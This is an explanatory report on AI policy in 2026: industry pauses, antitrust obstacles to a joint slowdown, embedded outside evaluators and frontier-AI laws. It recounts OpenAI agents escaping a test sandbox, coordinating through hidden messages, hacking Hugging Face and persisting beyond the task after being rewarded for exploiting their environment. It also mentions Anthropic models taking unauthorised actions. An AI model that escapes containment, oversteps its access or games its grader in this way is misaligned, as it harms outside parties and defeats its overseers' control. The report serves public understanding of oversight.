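The White House's review covers models that a developer is about to share with outsiders, so it probably would not have applied to the model OpenAI had built for its own research that was behind the summer's most serious AI incident. In July 2026, agents running on that model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI then slowed its own work, and Anthropic suspended some of its training. By September, the heads of both companies wanted the leading developers to slow down together. A company is free to pause alone, but a joint pause may be illegal under American antitrust law.

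### An escape during testing

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran on isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another in a shared internal system, and broke into outside services that might hold a solution.

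Holland & Knight says that about 1,200 agents escaped and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would require more. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models had sometimes been rewarded in training for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

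OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related failure in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 21 July the company disclosed that its models were responsible. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

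### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused some of its AI development but never stopped it altogether. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes several halts of different lengths. Some involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
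| Frontier models running code or using internet tools on research computers | Stopped at once, then resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and tests of Astra, its next model | Many still on hold on 18 August, until they met stricter security rules |

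Astra was a second reason for caution. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of such abilities. In April Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but only after building the model.

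OpenAI used its two-week pause to isolate its research computers better and to monitor more of its training. If staff receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should now pause the activity that triggered it. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, this would mean a lasting slowdown of about a sixth for the affected work. Over a year, that may well delay the work more than the pause did.

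OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding about its hacking abilities. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. These delays are short even for this industry. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), and two weeks is about a ninth of that time.

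### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic also had incidents, though smaller ones. In July it disclosed three cases in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on them for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. By 1 September it had resumed most of the training.

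Chinese developers carried on, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. When Astra appeared, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI was no longer releasing models as quickly as its rivals and open-weight developers. But OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind, since the two models that passed AISI's hardened-network test in December were both versions of Astra. This is only weak evidence that a company can pause alone without falling far behind, because OpenAI's closest competitor had partly stopped at the same time.

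Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's abilities. OpenAI's explanation is easier to believe because, as Felstead recalls, no laboratory paused after tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

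On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this immediately and on its own authority, and it probably gave up less than it would have by pausing training. But the company learns less from tests without internet access about how a model will behave when customers connect it to the internet.

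Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer's changes of pace a good first step. But he told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI and Anthropic had each decided independently what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a more systematic slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

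He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show many of the problems researchers want to study. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent that time on alignment.

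The essay proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic has committed to. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

Holland & Knight describes two forms such limits could take. The companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before continuing. The companies could also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

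As an invented example, suppose each company would normally quadruple the computing power of its largest training run every year, but they all agree only to double it. A sixteenfold increase would then take four years instead of two, which would provide the extra time Amodei wants. But a company that secretly continued to quadruple would be using twice as much computing power as the others after one year and four times as much after two. Few companies would keep such a promise for long unless they could check on one another, which is why Amodei wants evaluators inside them first.

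Checkpoints would leave more room for competition than a cap on computing power. A company that passed the tests early could move on while its rivals were still working on theirs, so every company would have a commercial reason to get good at alignment, which a cap would not provide. But inspectors can probably measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is aligned.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei's call the same day. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

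### Why a pact to slow down is different

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and they usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are normally illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the justification.

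When Anthropic tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, both companies can make their products safer while remaining free to decide what to build and when to sell it. An agreement to slow down would restrict one of the main things they compete on, which is how fast their models improve. Claude's paying customers get a better model next year partly because Anthropic is afraid of losing them to ChatGPT. If the two companies have agreed how fast to improve, Anthropic has less reason to worry about losing those customers.

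Under antitrust law, good intentions may not protect AI companies that agree to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The association argued that competing on price would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The court rejected this defence because, as Felstead explains, the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition produces better results. AI companies that defended a slowdown by pointing to the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

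They would also have some better arguments. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies, so customers' choices cannot be relied on to prevent it. Courts also do not always apply the per se rule to limits on output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may instead apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar arrangements, or where a product could not exist without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game.

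The risk also depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
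| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to test their models and to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor; if one company's model fails, the others pause similar work | Uncertain, because it is easier to defend but still works like a joint restriction |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation compels developers to pause | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

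A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm promises, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. But Felstead points out that these measures are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk, though it would be much less useful for sustaining a pause.

A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of losing, because successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a court found that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less, they would have lost $12 each, or $120 million in total, and the companies would owe $360 million. A company might win such a case after years of litigation, but the prospect could still deter it from joining a pact.

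### What the existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 was meant to reduce this fear for joint research. If competitors carry out a qualifying venture under a contract, courts must apply the rule of reason. The participants can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, or $120 million in the example, by notifying the government. Felstead thinks joint work on tests of dangerous abilities would probably qualify.

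The act is a poor fit for an agreement to slow development. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide a product, and a promise to delay releases would clearly be one. The exclusion is less clear about a promise to limit training, but Felstead doubts that the act protects development pauses either. He suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to defined safety risks.

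In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that companies could generally share technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, describes the statement as a useful template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports. But it warns that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

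Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has since drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. That exemption would make it safer for OpenAI to warn its rivals about behaviour like its agents' in July. It is less clear that a promise to train smaller models would count as "assistance".

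Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, and it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A letter would be quite useful to companies that want to share incident reports, where the legal risk is already low, but much less reassuring to companies planning a binding limit on training.

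The two agencies used to offer broader guidance. Under their 2000 guidelines, they generally left a collaboration alone if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. The leading AI companies would have struggled to qualify. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded to the inquiry by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

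Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might reach further than any of these. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for future research. The president could use it without waiting for Congress, but opponents would surely dispute whether slowing the country's own AI companies helps national defence.

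### How officials replied

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei as asking for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The industry later seems to have wanted more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

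The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He referred to the 2014 statement and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

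Two Biden administration officials were also sceptical. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

These answers are mostly right about sharing information. Rival developers already share some. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to counter Chinese copying of their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, declined to comment on that case but said his staff monitored such matters. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still stop unlawful collaboration.

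But a company cannot learn from these replies whether it may promise its rivals to limit its next training run. Favorable guidance would not settle this either, because an agency can explain how it intends to enforce the law but cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed.

Most antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar position to the officials, opposing a formal exemption but seeing value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, saying that the engineers' case may forbid it and that the agencies lack the expertise. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes give companies more room for joint safety work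 than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

### The consumers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay and before the agencies had decided. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and they seek triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

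Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the supportive replies from the heads of the other companies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

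The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Courts do not normally find a conspiracy just because competitors watch one another and behave alike, and an executive who praises an essay has not promised to slow down by any particular amount. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, but weeks of talks about safety tests could be lawful. They may also have difficulty showing a loss, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since September.

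The suit could discourage pauses even if it fails. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, WPXI reported. The delay is lawful if the company decided on it alone, but the plaintiffs could present it in court as Anthropic's part of an agreement with its competitors. A company that has publicly called for joint restraint therefore takes some legal risk when it slows its own work.

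The case still appears to be pending in early December, with no reported ruling. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the most powerful technology companies control its safety.

### A safety pact or a cartel

The case for an antitrust exemption starts from the collective action problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a developer that pauses alone mainly falls behind its competitors, and an agreement to pause together is illegal, then the law forbids the kind of pause that would do the most good. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. But he opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide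 ordinary collusion.

Opponents suspect that the companies would use an antitrust exemption to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies would have a financial incentive to collude, because if the leading companies slowed down together, each could keep charging the same price while spending less on its next model. They could also set safety thresholds that their own models met easily but a newcomer's did not. An honest safety pact and a cartel might look much the same for the first year, so an exemption would need an outside body with access to the companies' evidence and the power to end the arrangement.

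The companies' ownership ties make outsiders more suspicious. aicentral points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Both investors also sell their own AI services.

Critics had raised a related objection to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. According to aicentral, an April analysis in ProMarket argued that the programme could violate section 1 because its members shared sensitive technical information and had exclusive use of a model that Anthropic described as far beyond anything available to the public. The analysis also noted that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

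The antitrust argument is weaker here than against an agreement to slow development. Anthropic chose on its own whom to supply, which companies may usually do, and the members used the model to find flaws in software, not to limit what they sold. What the members share also resembles the threat sharing that the agencies approved in 2014. The more serious concern is the effect on companies left out. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had the model from the launch, and a smaller security firm without it might have lost customers to them. Anthropic has since admitted many more organisations, which reduces that harm. The concern would grow if existing members gained a say over which of their competitors could join.

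A law that limits every developer would avoid much of this dispute. Companies that obey a binding limit are not conspiring, so they would not need an exemption, and public officials rather than company executives would set the limit. One expert in the Chamber of Commerce's survey preferred regulation in advance for a similar reason, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep AI safe. A law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pact. An exemption only permits companies to cooperate, so a single large developer that stayed out could put the rest under pressure to speed up again.

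The companies might answer that they can agree on a limit in weeks while Congress may take years, but a new statutory exemption also has to pass Congress, which reduces their speed advantage. Under regulation, legislators could set the wrong limit and be slow to correct it. As a compromise, Congress could require developers to pause when their models cross certain thresholds, and let a regulator revise those thresholds as the technology changes.

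Felstead considered a binding law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. On 3 September, the day Astra came out, two members of Congress introduced the first bill to pause AI development. Semafor described the bill as largely symbolic.

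## Outside checks: embedded evaluators, the White House Accord and binding law

Any limit on training, whether companies agree on it or a law imposes it, needs someone who can check that each developer complies. Amodei therefore put outside evaluators first in his September plan for slowing AI development. Within three weeks, six companies had accepted a weaker version of the idea in a pact at the White House. Illinois had already gone further in one respect, with a law that requires independent audits from January 2027.

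### What embedded evaluators are for

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Other outside testers usually get a model for a few weeks and try to make it misbehave. They may discover a dangerous ability, but they can't see whether the company kept its monitoring on or what its engineers said when an alarm went off.

Amodei wants evaluators who can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would also report incidents and help assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one team had seen warning signs that senior staff failed to appreciate. An outsider who talked to that team every week might have asked why nobody had acted.

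Anthropic committed itself to such evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access that day.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given inside access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

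Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason to. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

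METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact passages in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. Readers will know that something is missing, but METR may struggle to explain why it matters. METR's heavily redacted November report on the speed of Anthropic's research does not test these terms, because that work began earlier and separately, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat.

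NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and Anthropic became more open only late in the negotiations.

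An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It can still pay them a fee, though, and a small non-profit can quickly come to depend on one. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators, and since no law in force requires it to have any, it could presumably dismiss them and accept some bad publicity.

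The company compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the government. A bank may have to pay fees that help fund them, but it cannot choose or remove them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the tasks of the four organisations it chose:

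- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
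- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for Apollo are much tighter than those for METR at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four specific claims about whether models subvert human control |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | With employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
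| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Information it cannot practically share, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined but can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

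Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

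According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and thought the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to Apollo.

None of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the main job Amodei had in mind. METR had asked to investigate internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but got a narrower assignment. It can still set its own priorities within it, and it will see intermediate versions of models and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see. A close study of one training run is not what Altman promised, though it could well uncover more than a general look at the company.

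### The White House Accord

OpenAI linked its programme to another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. Six executives signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September: Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk.

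Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives the wording of the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company accepted. In short, they are:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
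3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles how a large company checks its accounts, with bookkeepers, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But outside accountants follow common standards, and the law requires listed companies to hire them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company that gave a consultant two weeks and a slide presentation could claim to have satisfied the third layer, just as Anthropic can with METR.

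The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reported, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, so the companies will have to be careful about what they agree to.

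The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg thought several layers of audits should make people more confident in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

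The accord committed Meta, Google and xAI in principle to outside assessment. That is more companies than Anthropic could have persuaded by example in two weeks. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

### What binding law adds

A law can impose duties on a company that never volunteered, punish it for breaking them and let an official stop a release. The American state laws do the first two, and the European Union's AI Act, as written, does all three.

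| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In force since 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training | The same | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵; officials can add smaller models |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; summarise risks from internal use every quarter; protect whistleblowers | Similar, plus registration, but no whistleblower rules | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models |
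| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Depends on severity, under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside audit | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used one | The same | Not compulsory |
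| Power to stop a model | None | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

In both states, the fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies headquartered outside New York are not exempt from its law if their models operate in the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York has also created an office to write rules and oversee developers, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a research centre at Binghamton University that will help the office review companies' safety frameworks. New York will therefore have staff to review what companies submit, which matters as much as requiring them to submit it.

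CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European law covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The European law is the most demanding of the three, but its enforcement record is very short because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026.

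For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of revenue, whereas a 3% fine would be $600 million. A company that could gain a week on its rivals by skipping a safety report might consider California's fine worth paying, unless it feared the publicity or penalties for several violations at once.

#### How a promise becomes enforceable

California and New York can penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework. If OpenAI wrote Altman's pledge of employee-like access into its framework, the pledge would become a legal duty. The company could amend the framework later, but New York's law would require it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

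This also gives companies a reason to promise less in the documents they submit under the law. In a commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A careful lawyer would probably advise every developer to do the same.

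A compulsory outside audit would limit how much a developer could conceal with a vague document. New York's first draft included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the California law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Illinois kept the requirement. Its law also makes large developers run an anonymous internal reporting system and give monthly updates to employees who raise a concern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

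#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, relying on much older kinds of law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 may not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that developers must report: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. No one reported any injuries, so the break-in may have been reportable only if the agents had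 deceived OpenAI in this way.

OpenAI has since asked California to fill much of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data. This closely matches what OpenAI's own agents did.

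Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He alleges at least 80 incidents, which would come to only $200,000 if the court counted each as one violation. His other demands are much more serious. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

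Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of outside messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. As a state attorney general, he can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more, whereas Apollo can only tell the public that OpenAI refused. But Bonta opened his investigation two months after the break-in, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed the problem before the break-in happened.

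### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Anthropic used to support laws that mainly required transparency, including those in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Amodei argued that this was no longer enough, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and national security that Claude Mythos Preview had shown. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his alternative, which is modelled on aircraft inspection. Qualified outsiders would test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed.

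Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded new developer with no customers yet, which the revenue tests in California and New York would exempt from the most extensive duties.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes both in detail. The table also includes relevant measures Anthropic had already adopted.

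| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does voluntarily | If rivals abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment at release, and also when training or internal use begins; make companies disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports, which also cover internal models | Keeps most of its value |
| Testing and audits | Require tests by the government or authorised outsiders; let officials stop a release, training or internal use | Lets outsiders test its models and review its reports, but gives none of them power to stop a model | Loses some force, because users can switch to untested models |
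| Embedded evaluators | Require employee-like access | Has admitted METR's team | Keeps its value at Anthropic, but cannot verify a joint slowdown |
| Waiting period | Keep a much stronger model from helping to improve its successor for about 60 to 90 days, or longer if officials extend the period | Is trying a 14-day wait | Loses much of its force |
| Safety standards that rise with ability | Let officials block training or deployment when safeguards fall short | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks; strengthened security and alignment work | The security work keeps its value, but the delay loses much of its force |

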